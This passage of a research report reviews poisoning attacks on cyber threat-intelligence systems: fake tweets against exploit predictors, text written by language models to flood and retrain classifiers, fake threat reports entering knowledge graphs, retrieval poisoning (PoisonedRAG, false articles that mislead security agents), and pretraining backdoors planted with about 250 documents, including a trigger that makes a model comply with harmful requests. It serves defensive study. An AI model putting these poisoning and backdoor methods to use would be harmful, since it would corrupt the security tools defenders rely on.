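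The attacker can't add vulnerabilities to the public databases, so they choose existing unexploited ones that resemble the target, such as those that affect the same product. They then tweet about these vulnerabilities in the words people use about the target. After retraining, the predictor associates those words with unexploited vulnerabilities and gives the target a lower score.

The researchers tried this on a version of the 2015 predictor trained to recognise vulnerabilities with public exploit code, which 268 of the 4,140 vulnerabilities had. They simulated 1,932 attacks, each of which could alter the tweets about at most 20 vulnerabilities. Only 6% succeeded, even though the attacker knew everything about the predictor. Many attacks reached the limit of 20 because there were too few similar vulnerabilities and the features from outside Twitter still worked against the attack. The successful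 attacks were hard to notice because they altered the tweets about seven vulnerabilities on average and caused no measurable drop in overall performance.

In his dissertation, Suciu raised the limit and ran 289 attacks on his larger predictor in each of eight settings, again giving the attacker complete knowledge.

| Vulnerabilities covered by fake tweets | Features imitated for each | Successful attacks | Average share of performance kept |
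|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7–8% | 99% |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 97% |
| 500 | 10 | 23–24% | 95% |
| 500 | 50 | 53–56% | 87% |

The ranges cover two rules for how closely the chosen vulnerabilities had to resemble the target, but the choice of rule hardly affected the results. The number of vulnerabilities the attacker could tweet about mattered most, and five hundred is only about 1% of Suciu's collection. He estimates that an attack of this size takes thousands of accounts, and 5,000 accounts would have cost $800 in 2021. The strongest version of the attack also made the predictor 13% worse overall, which an attentive developer might notice.

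Suciu and colleagues also found that an attack's success depended on what the attacker could change. They attacked a model that uses signs visible from outside, such as misconfigured servers and blacklisted addresses, to predict whether an organisation will suffer a data breach. The data covered 2,292 organisations, 382 of which had been breached. In one scenario the attacker had compromised a blacklist, and in the other they had broken into a few organisations and misused their servers to get them blacklisted. The attack succeeded in 5% of cases when the attacker could influence only a few of the model's features, and in 63% when they could influence more. Fake accounts would not be enough for either scenario, since both require breaking into computers.

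### Does it help to keep the system secret?

All the results so far, apart from the blabbering attacker's, assume an attacker who knows the system well. Suciu and colleagues also asked how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions: the *features* they know, their knowledge of the learning *algorithm*, the training examples (*instances*) available to them, and their *leverage*, meaning the features they can change. They varied these dimensions in attacks on an image classifier and an Android malware detector, but not on the exploit or breach predictors.

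The attack on the malware detector succeeded in 50% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge. An attacker who could see only 60% of the features succeeded in 12%, and one who could see 20% succeeded in 3%. Both would have greatly overestimated their chances, because the attack seemed to work more than three-quarters of the time on their own copies of the detector. Other gaps in knowledge lowered the success rate less. It fell to between 33% and 35% when the attacker was unsure of the algorithm or its settings, and to 27% when they had only a tenth of the training examples. An attacker who knew everything but could change only about 40% of the features succeeded in 32% of cases.

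Secret features therefore look like the best protection for a malware detector. A predictor based on public tweets can't rely on keeping its features secret, because an attacker could work out the most useful ones from the same data, as Dumitraș points out.

Such a predictor can still limit the attacker's influence by using features that Twitter users can't change, but in Suciu's predictor, the features that were hardest to poison were also far less informative. Ten days after disclosure, a version that used only words from tweets scored 0.39, while one that used only the vulnerability databases scored 0.11.

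Zong, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media*, agree that methods based on keywords and message volume are open to attack by bots. They propose instead a classifier that estimates from the wording of each tweet whether its author considers a threat severe. An analyst can trace a forecast back to individual tweets and decide whether to trust the people who wrote them. Zong and colleagues claim only that this is "somewhat less prone" to manipulation, and it relies on the analyst to recognise fake accounts. The forecasts also rested on about ten tweets per vulnerability on average, and such a small number would help an attacker.

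### What fake accounts cost now

The price of bulk accounts has risen since 2015. Suciu checked the same website again and found a price of $160 per thousand in both November 2019 and August 2021, with about 8,800 and 11,800 accounts in stock, respectively. At that price, 15,000 accounts would cost $2,400.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has more recent figures for more than 500 platforms. It tracks the price of one component of a fake account, text-message verification, in which a platform sends a code to a phone number to check that a person is registering. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for buyers. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

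| Platform | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Verifications for 15,000 accounts on X would cost $1,500 at ten cents each. The prices of $255 in 2015 and $2,400 in 2021 aren't directly comparable because they were for finished accounts. A buyer of verifications still has to create the accounts and give them a history.

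Some verifications also fail. When the researchers tried to register American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large provider worked 21% of the time, and those from another worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, because many platforms block virtual phone numbers. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts, a ten-cent verification would cost about 48 cents per working account at the lower success rate and 11 cents at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, 15,000 accounts would cost roughly $7,000, a small sum for a company or a state.

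The price of verifying a fake account also differs by country. Averaged across platforms, it was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. Strict rules in one country do little to protect a threat-detection system that collects posts from around the world, because an attacker can register accounts wherever it is cheapest. Some platforms now show where an account comes from, but many vendors also sell ways around these labels.

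Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers behind the index, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". That is true of registration, but the full copycat also needs accounts that look popular, which the same market can partly supply. Large vendors sell followers in bulk, and an earlier study by another member of the Cambridge team found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. These prices cover only parts of a convincing network, so they don't give a total cost for the 2015 study's strongest attacker.

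### Accounts run by language models

Software can now also write the posts. The University of Cambridge cites an earlier study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. If each account posted 20 tweets about vulnerabilities, the total would be 22,800, more than twice the number that seriously damaged Suciu's predictor. The study shows that people can run such a network, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used one against a threat-detection system.

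Language models would make little difference to the attacks described so far. Suciu and colleagues observed that a string of keywords is enough to fool a classifier that looks at words one by one, though they suggested in 2018 that a more sophisticated attacker might generate language to make the posts seem legitimate. Fluent text matters more when the classifier considers word order, or when an analyst reads the post before accepting it. According to Roozenbeek, bots can now also tailor their messages to other accounts, which could make fake accounts appear to discuss and confirm each other's reports. In 2015, an attacker with 15,000 accounts would have had to write those conversations or repeat the same text.

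### Which of the 2015 limits still hold?

The first limit, that an attacker can't remove genuine posts, still holds. Suciu repeated it in 2021, and neither cheaper accounts nor better text changes it. But it protects less than it seemed to in 2015. If a predictor records only whether a word is present, the genuine tweets remain in the data but no longer distinguish one vulnerability from another. There are also few genuine tweets, since the median vulnerability in Suciu's collection drew 12 tweets.

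The second limit, that cheap fake accounts are easy to spot, is weaker now. A newly registered account without followers is still easy to filter out, but an attacker can buy followers and comments and generate plausible posts at little cost. Sabottke and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not control an account's verification status or creation date. Neither is a firm barrier now. X has since begun to sell its verification mark by subscription, and although nobody can backdate an account, some vendors resell existing ones with their original creation dates.

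A record of useful posts is harder to buy. Suciu considered training only on tweets from the 10% of users whose past tweets had been most informative about exploits. To get a new account into that group, an attacker would have to post timely, accurate tweets about exploited vulnerabilities, which would improve the predictor in the meantime.

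## What happens when fake threat reports enter a retraining loop?

The exploit predictor took its labels from Symantec or a public archive, so fake accounts could not change them. A retraining loop removes that protection, because an attacker who fools both the classifier and the analyst also chooses the label.

Shafee and colleagues tested a retraining loop in *False Alarms, Real Damage* (revised January 2026). They wrote texts to fool a classifier, measured how many could reach an analyst's screen, and retrained the classifier on the texts it had accepted.

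### Texts that only sound like threats

The experiment used 31,281 labelled tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 are about security threats. Its main target was a successor to the Twitter classifier described earlier. Dionisio, Alves and colleagues (2020) presented this successor in *Towards end-to-end Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Multi-Task Learning*. It uses one network both to classify posts and to extract details such as product names.

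On clean data, this specialised network and a good chatbot are about equally accurate. *Evaluation of LLM Chatbots for OSINT-based Cyber Threat Awareness* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2024) reports an F1 of 0.94 for GPT-4 on Twitter data from the same research group, and cites scores of almost 95% for the specialised network.

For each of the 11,074 threat tweets, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a harmless text that kept a few of the tweet's most telling words. In one example, the abbreviation RCE, which normally stands for "remote code execution", becomes part of the name of a configuration module. The text has the vocabulary and layout of a vulnerability report but announces a system upgrade, so its correct label is "irrelevant".

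Three security professionals then each reviewed a third of the texts and together rejected 1,340 that did not resemble security content. Of the remaining 9,734, the specialised network accepted 9,402 as threats, a false positive rate of 97%. The rate was 75% for GPT-4o, which had written the texts, and 68% for GPT-5-mini. These rates apply only to texts written to deceive, whereas the 2019 version of the specialised network wrongly flagged 9% of ordinary irrelevant posts.

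Shafee and colleagues also give a figure of 85% for the specialised network, which is the same 9,402 texts divided by all 11,074. This is the share of all the texts that both a person and the network accepted, whereas the 97% covers only texts that the person had already approved. They don't report how the network would have classified the 1,340 texts that the person rejected, so its acceptance rate on the full set could be anywhere from 85%, if it would have rejected them all, to 97%, if it would have accepted them all.

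The attacker in this experiment could see which texts the target network accepted. A real attacker might not, because someone who posts on X usually can't see whether a company's internal system flagged the post. The researchers used this information to revise their instructions to GPT-4o until the network accepted more than 80% of the texts. This made little difference against the specialised network, which also accepted 87% of the texts written before the revisions. GPT-4o accepted only 51% of those earlier texts.

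Posting all 11,074 texts would take about 550 accounts at 20 posts each. At ten cents per phone verification on X, verifying those accounts would cost about $55.

### From evasion to flooding

An attacker who can get one text past a classifier can send thousands. For the flooding test, Shafee and colleagues added two other kinds of text. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword each threat tweet ten times, which produced texts that repeat real information. They also used fixed rules to swap details in threat tweets, such as the type of malware, which can make a true report false.

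| Kind of text | Sent to the classifier | Accepted as threats | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts that sound like threats | 9,734 | 9,402 | 97% |
| Rewordings of threat tweets | 110,740 | 97,865 | 88% |
| Threat tweets with swapped details | 23,547 | 19,266 | 82% |

The classifier accepted 126,533 texts in total, or 11 for every genuine threat tweet in the collection. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

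The real burden on analysts could be much smaller. The test measured what the classifier let through, but no analyst reviewed those posts. A system that groups similar posts, as SYNAPSE does, might show ten rewordings of the same tweet as a single alert. Grouping would probably help less against fakes with swapped details, because a report about a different product can look like a new threat.

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who generates so many feints that human operators lack the attention to find the real attacks among them. The paper models feints and real attacks as a random sequence of alerts and compares ways of managing the operator's attention. Risk was lowest when the system highlighted some alerts and let the operator deliberately ignore others.

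A follow-up, *RADAMS* (2021), distinguishes these attacks from feints that exploit flaws in the detection software. It also separates human weaknesses that short training can reduce, such as poor security awareness, from innate ones such as limited attention. Better-trained analysts would therefore still be vulnerable to a large enough flood of alerts. Ignoring some alerts is also risky in open-source intelligence, where the first warning may be a single post.

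A tired analyst might also let more fakes into the training data, though Shafee and colleagues did not measure this.

### Seven rounds of retraining

For the poisoning test, the researchers used the 9,402 harmless texts that had passed both the professionals and the specialised network. They added these texts, labelled as threats, to the training data in seven batches of random size and retrained the network after each batch. They did not use the rewordings or the tweets with swapped details.

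| Round | Fakes added so far | Share of training data | Threats missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.6% | 734 | 638 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 4.6% | 921 | 910 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 12.6% | 1,000 | 890 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 16.1% | 1,508 | 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 7,242 | 18.8% | 750 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
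| 6 | 8,734 | 21.8% | 3,876 | 2,399 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 9,402 | 23.1% | 5,537 | 2,373 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The shares in the third column are calculated as if all 31,281 genuine tweets were in the training data. The researchers do not say how they divided the data, but they describe the labels as almost balanced by the end. This fits the assumption, under which 20,476 examples are labelled as threats and 20,207 as irrelevant. If they had kept a fifth of the tweets for testing, the final share would be 27%. The fakes grow from 4% of the examples labelled as threats in the first round to 46% in the last.

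The network still performed well at first, with an F1 of 0.90 when 4,500 fakes made up about one in eight training examples. It's unclear how much the fakes lowered that score, because there is no score for the network before poisoning or after retraining on clean data.

Performance then dropped sharply. In the third round, 3,000 new fakes lowered F1 by 0.015, while in the seventh, 668 lowered it by 0.123. Per fake, the last batch did almost 40 times as much damage, although it raised the poisoned share by little more than one percentage point. In the word-count example, by contrast, the first posts did the most harm. If the test covered the whole collection, the network misclassified 25% of the tweets by the last round. That is less than the 30% error that Kearns and Li's worst-case bound allows at that poisoned share.

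The reported results for round 5 contain an error. In the other rounds, the number of missed threats roughly matches the recall figure if the test included all 11,074 threat tweets. In round 5, 750 missed threats would mean a recall of 0.93, but the reported recall is 0.77, which corresponds to about 2,550 missed threats. The count of false alarms doesn't fit either. Together, the two counts give an F1 of 0.92, which would mean the network recovered to its second-round level before collapsing. The reported F1 of 0.78 fits the decline between rounds 4 and 6, so the counts are probably wrong.

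### Why would the network miss real threats?

The direction of the damage is harder to explain than the misprint. All the fakes were labeled "threat", so one would expect the network to raise more false alarms. Precision should fall, and recall should hold steady or even rise.

Suppose a word appears in half of the genuine threat tweets and in one in twenty of the others. A tweet with that word is then a threat 85% of the time. If the 9,402 fakes are counted as threats and half of them also contain the word, the figure rises to 91%. A model that relied on this word would become more likely to flag a real threat that contained it.

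The reported results show the opposite. Going by the counts of missed threats and false alarms, the network flagged 10,978 tweets in the first round and only 7,910 in the last, even though the share of threat labels in its training data had grown from about 36% to 50%. False alarms rose by 1,735, but missed threats rose by 4,803.

Shafee and colleagues explain that the accumulated mislabelled examples distort what the network has learned about each category, so it misclassifies genuine threats more often. This would account for a general loss of accuracy, but not for why most of the new errors are missed threats.

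Such fakes could lower recall by making a word such as "exploit" less typical of the examples labelled "threat", because they avoid real security content. In a simple model that multiplies the evidence from separate words, each word absent from the fakes would multiply the odds of "threat" by only 54% as much as before. The extra threat labels would raise the starting odds by a factor of 1.85, which would offset the loss from one such word but not from several. A real threat with three of them would end up with 29% of its original odds. However, the network in the experiment does not combine words in this way, and it could in principle learn to label both kinds of text as threats.

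The test data make the result even stranger. The counts suggest that the researchers tested on all 11,074 threat tweets, and the almost balanced labels suggest that the same tweets were in the training data. If both are true, then in the last round the network missed half of the threats it had just been trained on with correct labels. Neural networks usually do better on training examples than on new ones, so a failure this large could point to a problem in the training procedure. Labelling the fakes "irrelevant" would also produce missed threats, because the network would learn to associate security vocabulary with irrelevant posts, but the researchers' description of the labels is evidence against this.

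They also compared how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in the fakes and in real tweets. The averages and spreads were close, which they took, along with a cosine distance of 0.85, as evidence that the fakes imitate real reports well. But cosine distance is usually defined so that 0 means two sets of values point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles, so 0.85 indicates little similarity. The network may therefore respond rather differently to the fakes than to real threats, even when it gives both the same label.

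The reported collapse in F1 thus has no satisfactory explanation. Thousands of accepted fakes can probably damage a classifier, but the size and direction of the damage need confirmation.

### Would the fakes get past a real analyst?

The poisoning test assumes that every fake accepted by the network also survives human review. Only the three professionals reviewed the texts. Unlike an analyst on duty, they knew that all the texts were fake and judged only whether each one resembled security content. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge, and the reviewers' role in preparing the texts, could have biased the judgments. They used the same reviews in place of the system's human check because they lacked the resources for separate evaluators.

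An analyst who has to act on an alert would check whether it is true, perhaps by looking up the vulnerability's identifier, following a link or visiting the vendor's website. A careful reader might reject many of these fakes without looking anything up, because a post about a system upgrade doesn't describe a threat.

The outcome depends heavily on how many fakes analysts catch. If they rejected nine in ten of the 9,402 fakes, about 940 would enter the training data. That is between the counts in the first and second rounds, where F1 was still above 0.9. Analysts would have to accept almost half of the fakes to reach the third round's 4,500.

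People can be poor at this task, at least when they judge text. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten professional threat hunters labelled most fake reports as true, and were as likely to judge a fake report true as an authentic one. The sample was small, and the fakes were invented threat reports rather than harmless texts written to resemble them. Still, the experiment makes it unsafe to assume that human review would stop nearly everything.

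Systems that collect posts only from chosen accounts could stop fake reports much earlier. Shafee and colleagues deliberately studied collection from unverified sources, which can include dark web forums. They note that their poisoning attack may fail if an outside supplier trains the model on curated data.

### Newer models and related tests

Stronger language models have since replaced those in the experiment, so the results don't show how well a current model would recognise the fakes or how convincing its own fakes would be. GPT-5-mini's 68% is only slightly better than GPT-4o's 75%, and both models were tested on texts tuned against a different classifier. An attacker who tuned the texts against the chatbot itself might succeed more often.

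The specialised network is a more lasting concern, because an organisation may keep using a small classifier for years after better models appear. The tweets are old too, but in the revised version Shafee and colleagues found similar patterns after adding AnnoCTR, a collection of security texts of up to 1,000 characters. Together, the two collections include data up to 2024.

No one seems to have published a replication of the seven retraining rounds by October 2026. The closest recent test is *ARBITRA* (2026), which concerns models that extract attackers' techniques, groups and software from threat reports, using the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. In one of its attacks, which the paper calls semantic poisoning, an adversary rewrites a genuine report to remove the phrases a model would recognise while leaving the described behaviour unchanged. Unlike the fakes above, which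 invent threats, this attack hides a real one. It also changes the document the model reads, not its training data, so it is evasion by the definitions used here.

*AuthRank* (2025) also addresses false documents that a language model looks up while it works, and proposes scoring the credibility of their sources. Neither paper tests what happens when a model is retrained on its own mistakes.

A replication could settle much of the doubt by testing on tweets from a later period than the training data, as Dionísio and colleagues did with the original classifier. It could also retrain another copy of the network in seven rounds on the same number of genuine new threat tweets. If that copy kept its recall while the poisoned one lost half, the fakes would be the likely cause.

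## Are knowledge graphs and language models exposed in the same way?

The systems described so far sort items into categories. Newer ones store facts in a database that analysts can query, or use a large language model to answer questions about threats in full sentences. Public text reaches these systems by three routes.

On the first route, software extracts facts from threat reports and adds them to a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, such as "this campaign used this tool". On the second, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents about a question and a language model processes them before it answers. On the third, developers train the language model itself on public text, either in pretraining, when the model learns from a huge general collection, or in fine-tuning, when it learns a particular task from a smaller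 one.

Researchers use "poisoning" for all three cases, but only the third is data poisoning in the strict sense, because the false text changes what a model learns. In the other two cases, it corrupts what a model or an analyst reads. This difference matters most after someone discovers the false text.

| Route | What the false text changes | Does it change a model's training? | How to undo it |
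|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Stored facts | Only if someone trains a model on the graph | Delete the facts |
| Retrieval | Documents the model reads before answering | No | Delete the documents |
| Pretraining or fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Yes | Retrain or repair the model |

### False facts in a knowledge graph

The experiment with ten threat hunters mentioned in the previous section was part of a study of knowledge graphs. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on security text: 1,000 news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacker groups. They gave the model the opening of a genuine report and let it write the rest. The results mixed truth and error. One text placed APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored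 group, in Moscow, and another named the right WordPress plug-in but the wrong version and the wrong type of attack.

The researchers then fed a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, a long-running breach at a software vendor, into an existing extraction program. This program first marks the names of campaigns, tools and attack methods, and a neural network then classifies the relationships between them. From the fake report, the program added to the graph that the SolarWinds hack used two methods, "clicks an icon" and "connect the service".

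A query for campaigns that used "clicks an icon" now returned the SolarWinds hack. A query for the methods used in the SolarWinds hack returned four answers, two from genuine reports and two from the fake one.

The genuine reports did not protect the graph. In a classifier, genuine examples dilute false ones, but a query like this returns every matching fact, so a claim from one fake report appears next to facts that many reports support. Analysts could tell the two apart more easily if the graph recorded where each fact came from, as *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs* proposes.

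Ranade and colleagues demonstrated the graph attack with one worked example. They did not measure how often fake reports get through the extraction program or what share of a graph's answers would become wrong. The false answers were odd phrases that an analyst might well question. The researchers suggest that an attacker could do more harm by inserting chosen network addresses or program names so that a defence system treats them as harmless, but they left this for future work.

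### Could the threat hunters spot the fakes?

The ten participants had 2 to 30 years of experience, with an average of 15. The researchers used 56 genuine texts and 56 fakes that began with the same sentences. They split these into two sets so that nobody saw both a genuine text and its fake counterpart. Each participant judged 28 texts of each kind and was not allowed to look anything up.

| | Judged true | Judged false | Total |
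|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) | 280 |
| Fake texts | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) | 280 |

The participants were right in 266 of 560 judgments, or 47.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing. The paper gives an accuracy of 36.8%, but this doesn't match its counts. The gap between 74% and 79% is small enough to be due to chance.

The participants judged 76% of all the texts to be true, so they may have been inclined to trust anything that read like a threat report. The fakes they caught contained more language errors, which newer models make less often. *AuthRank* cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that also concluded that people can't recognise machine-written threat intelligence, whatever their background.

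The participants couldn't look anything up, so the experiment shows only that wording is a poor guide to whether something is fake. It didn't measure what share of fakes would survive an ordinary check.

### Documents that a model looks up

In a typical retrieval system, a program called a retriever converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers. It selects the few texts whose numbers are most similar to those of the question, and the language model reads them. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who wants the model to give a particular false answer *R* to a particular question *Q*. For *M* such questions, the attacker's problem is

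$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\, E(Q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)\big) = R_i\big]$$

Here *D* is the collection of genuine texts, Γ is the set of planted ones, and *E* is the few texts the retriever selects from both. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 when it doesn't. Because the model's parameters stay fixed, this formula doesn't need the second, inner optimisation in the formula for poisoning a classifier, where the attacker had to anticipate training.

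A planted text works only if the retriever selects it and the text then leads the model to give the false answer. Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. In the main test, the attacker could neither see the stored texts nor use the system's retriever or language model. The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public collections and planted five texts per question. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a Google model.

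| Collection | Genuine texts | False answers, two-part texts | False answers, plain false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 97% | 69% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 91% | 57% |

The last column covers texts that state the falsehood but lack the part meant to get them retrieved. They worked more than half the time, which suggests that false articles written for human readers could also mislead such a system.

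Five planted texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but the model read only five texts for each question, and 96% of those were planted. The attacker therefore has to outnumber only the genuine texts that the retriever would select for one question, not all those in the collection. The model usually had no genuine text to compare with the false ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a model weighs conflicting reports.

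The questions were about general knowledge, and each had a single correct answer. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of them correctly. The language models date from 2023 or earlier. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks achieved. According to the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an attacker can get such texts into a collection by posting them on Wikipedia, social media or public forums.

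Some systems combine the first two routes by building a knowledge graph from documents and giving the language model what a retriever finds in the graph. *KEPo* (2026) reports that the success rate of ordinary retrieval attacks drops by up to 80% against such systems, because extracting facts removes much of what makes the planted texts effective. It warns that these systems are still not robust and proposes an attack on the graph itself. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) considers an attacker who can see neither the documents nor the graph and has to infer the graph's contents from the questions users are likely to ask. It names cybersecurity as a field such an attacker might target.

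### Assistants for security work

*AuthRank* also includes a small test of its credibility score on a threat-intelligence assistant. The researchers assembled about 300 excerpts from security companies' reports, news articles and Wikipedia, then added an invented blog post about a web domain that the attacker planned to use later. The post described the domain as part of a harmless browser extension and recommended suppressing alerts about it. When asked about the domain, the assistant called it benign and cited the post's claims. With the credibility score switched on, it answered that it had no reliable information.

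This example covers only one domain and one post. In five further tests, which the researchers call illustrative, they planted ten false passages per question about well-known hacker groups, for instance that a Russian group was Chinese. The assistant answered four questions correctly and declined to answer one. The researchers report these answers only with the score switched on, so the tests don't show how much harm the passages would have done without it.

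*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) reports a larger test with AI agents that try to exploit vulnerabilities. The agents could search 8,651 articles explaining how people solved security exercises or attacked known flaws. The researchers wrote false articles in the same style, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the false article.

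For real vulnerabilities, the false claims were about a supposed safeguard in the software, such as a stricter parser. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, depended on how much prior knowledge the model had.

| Vulnerabilities | Number | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, such as Log4Shell | 3 | 0 |
| Disclosed after the model's training data ended | 8 | 7 |

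Opus 4.6 rejected only one recent claim, which was about Redis, a widely used database, and cited specific knowledge of how Redis works. An older version of the model had accepted the claim.

Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can check. It nearly always rejects a claim that the available source code contradicts. If the code doesn't settle the question, the outcome depends on the model's general knowledge. If the claim is about how other software behaves while running, the agent usually has neither kind of evidence and accepts the claim. In one exercise, Claude accepted a false claim when there was no competing evidence but rejected the same claim in the complete system, where it found contradicting code.

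This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it independently. The researchers categorized the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent had accepted the claim, so the categories were bound to fit the results fairly well. In some tests they also gave the agent the false article directly or withheld correct articles on the same subject.

Telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't reduced acceptance from 100% to about zero in five exercises, where the agent could fall back on source code. Searching for several sources helped only when a correct one existed.

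In both studies, the attack worked when there was little or no genuine information about the subject. Sabottke and colleagues offer the reassurance that an attacker can't remove genuine posts, but this helps little if nobody has written any yet. Threat intelligence is often about new flaws and unfamiliar domains, so its users would ask about such subjects more often than most people. An assistant with false information about a safeguard might tell a security team to leave a dangerous flaw for later. Park and colleagues didn't test this, because their agents were trying to exploit flaws, not detect or rank threats.

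### Text that goes into pretraining

False text in pretraining data can affect a model long after the author has deleted the text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) presented two poisoning attacks and examined their feasibility on ten popular datasets. Their work challenged the earlier impression that such datasets were too large to poison in practice.

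The first attack works because many datasets are not published as fixed files. A user may receive a list of web addresses and download the contents later, by which time someone may have changed them. The second targets sources that dataset makers copy at particular times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and moderators may not remove the edit in time to keep it out of the dataset. The researchers proposed checking that downloaded content is unchanged, copying pages in random order, and waiting for moderators to correct edits before using the content.

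Later work cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites discussed in the next section, is a later suspected case.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Under this assumption, poisoning a larger model takes more documents, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

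The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data. These documents linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text, so that a model with the backdoor would produce gibberish after the phrase. The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output.

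One hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. The table shows what a small share of the training text these documents made up, measured in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes).

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share in 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
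| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The 0.27% of Dolma that an attacker might reach through Wikipedia is about 1,700 times the share in the bottom row.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, they planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

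### Why can 250 documents be enough?

The word-count example from earlier in the report helps to explain this. Suppose that *m* planted documents contain the trigger followed by gibberish, and *c* genuine documents contain it followed by ordinary text. A model that simply counts would estimate the probability of gibberish after the trigger as

$$q = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, *c* is zero and *q* is 1, however many other documents there are. No clean text contradicts what the model learns from the planted documents.

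The word "exploit" is different because genuine posts contain it too. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 1,125 posts to make the word useless to the classifier. With 20 times as many genuine posts, the attacker would need 22,500. To degrade a classifier in general, an attacker has to counteract the genuine examples of the words it relies on, so the number of fakes needed grows with the amount of genuine data. The text classifier in the retraining experiment still had an F1 of 0.90 after 4,500 fakes.

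A model that only counted would learn the trigger from a single document. A neural network changes its parameters only a little at each training step, so it needs repeated examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive steps with poisoned examples matters, because a model needed more of these examples in total when many fell into the same step. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text between planted documents.

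When the researchers continued training on clean data alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. An attacker would lose much of the advantage by choosing a common trigger, such as the name of a popular web server, because genuine documents would show the model what normally follows it.

### From a planted trigger to a missed threat

The 250-document experiment poisoned models to produce gibberish and did not test whether they could recognise a threat. Souly and colleagues chose this simple behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether a more complex one would require more documents. To miss one kind of phishing message, a model would have to learn a more specific response and keep it through later training.

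After pretraining, developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. In one study, backdoors that produced gibberish survived such training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining. An organisation that turned a language model into a threat classifier would train it again, which might also weaken a backdoor.

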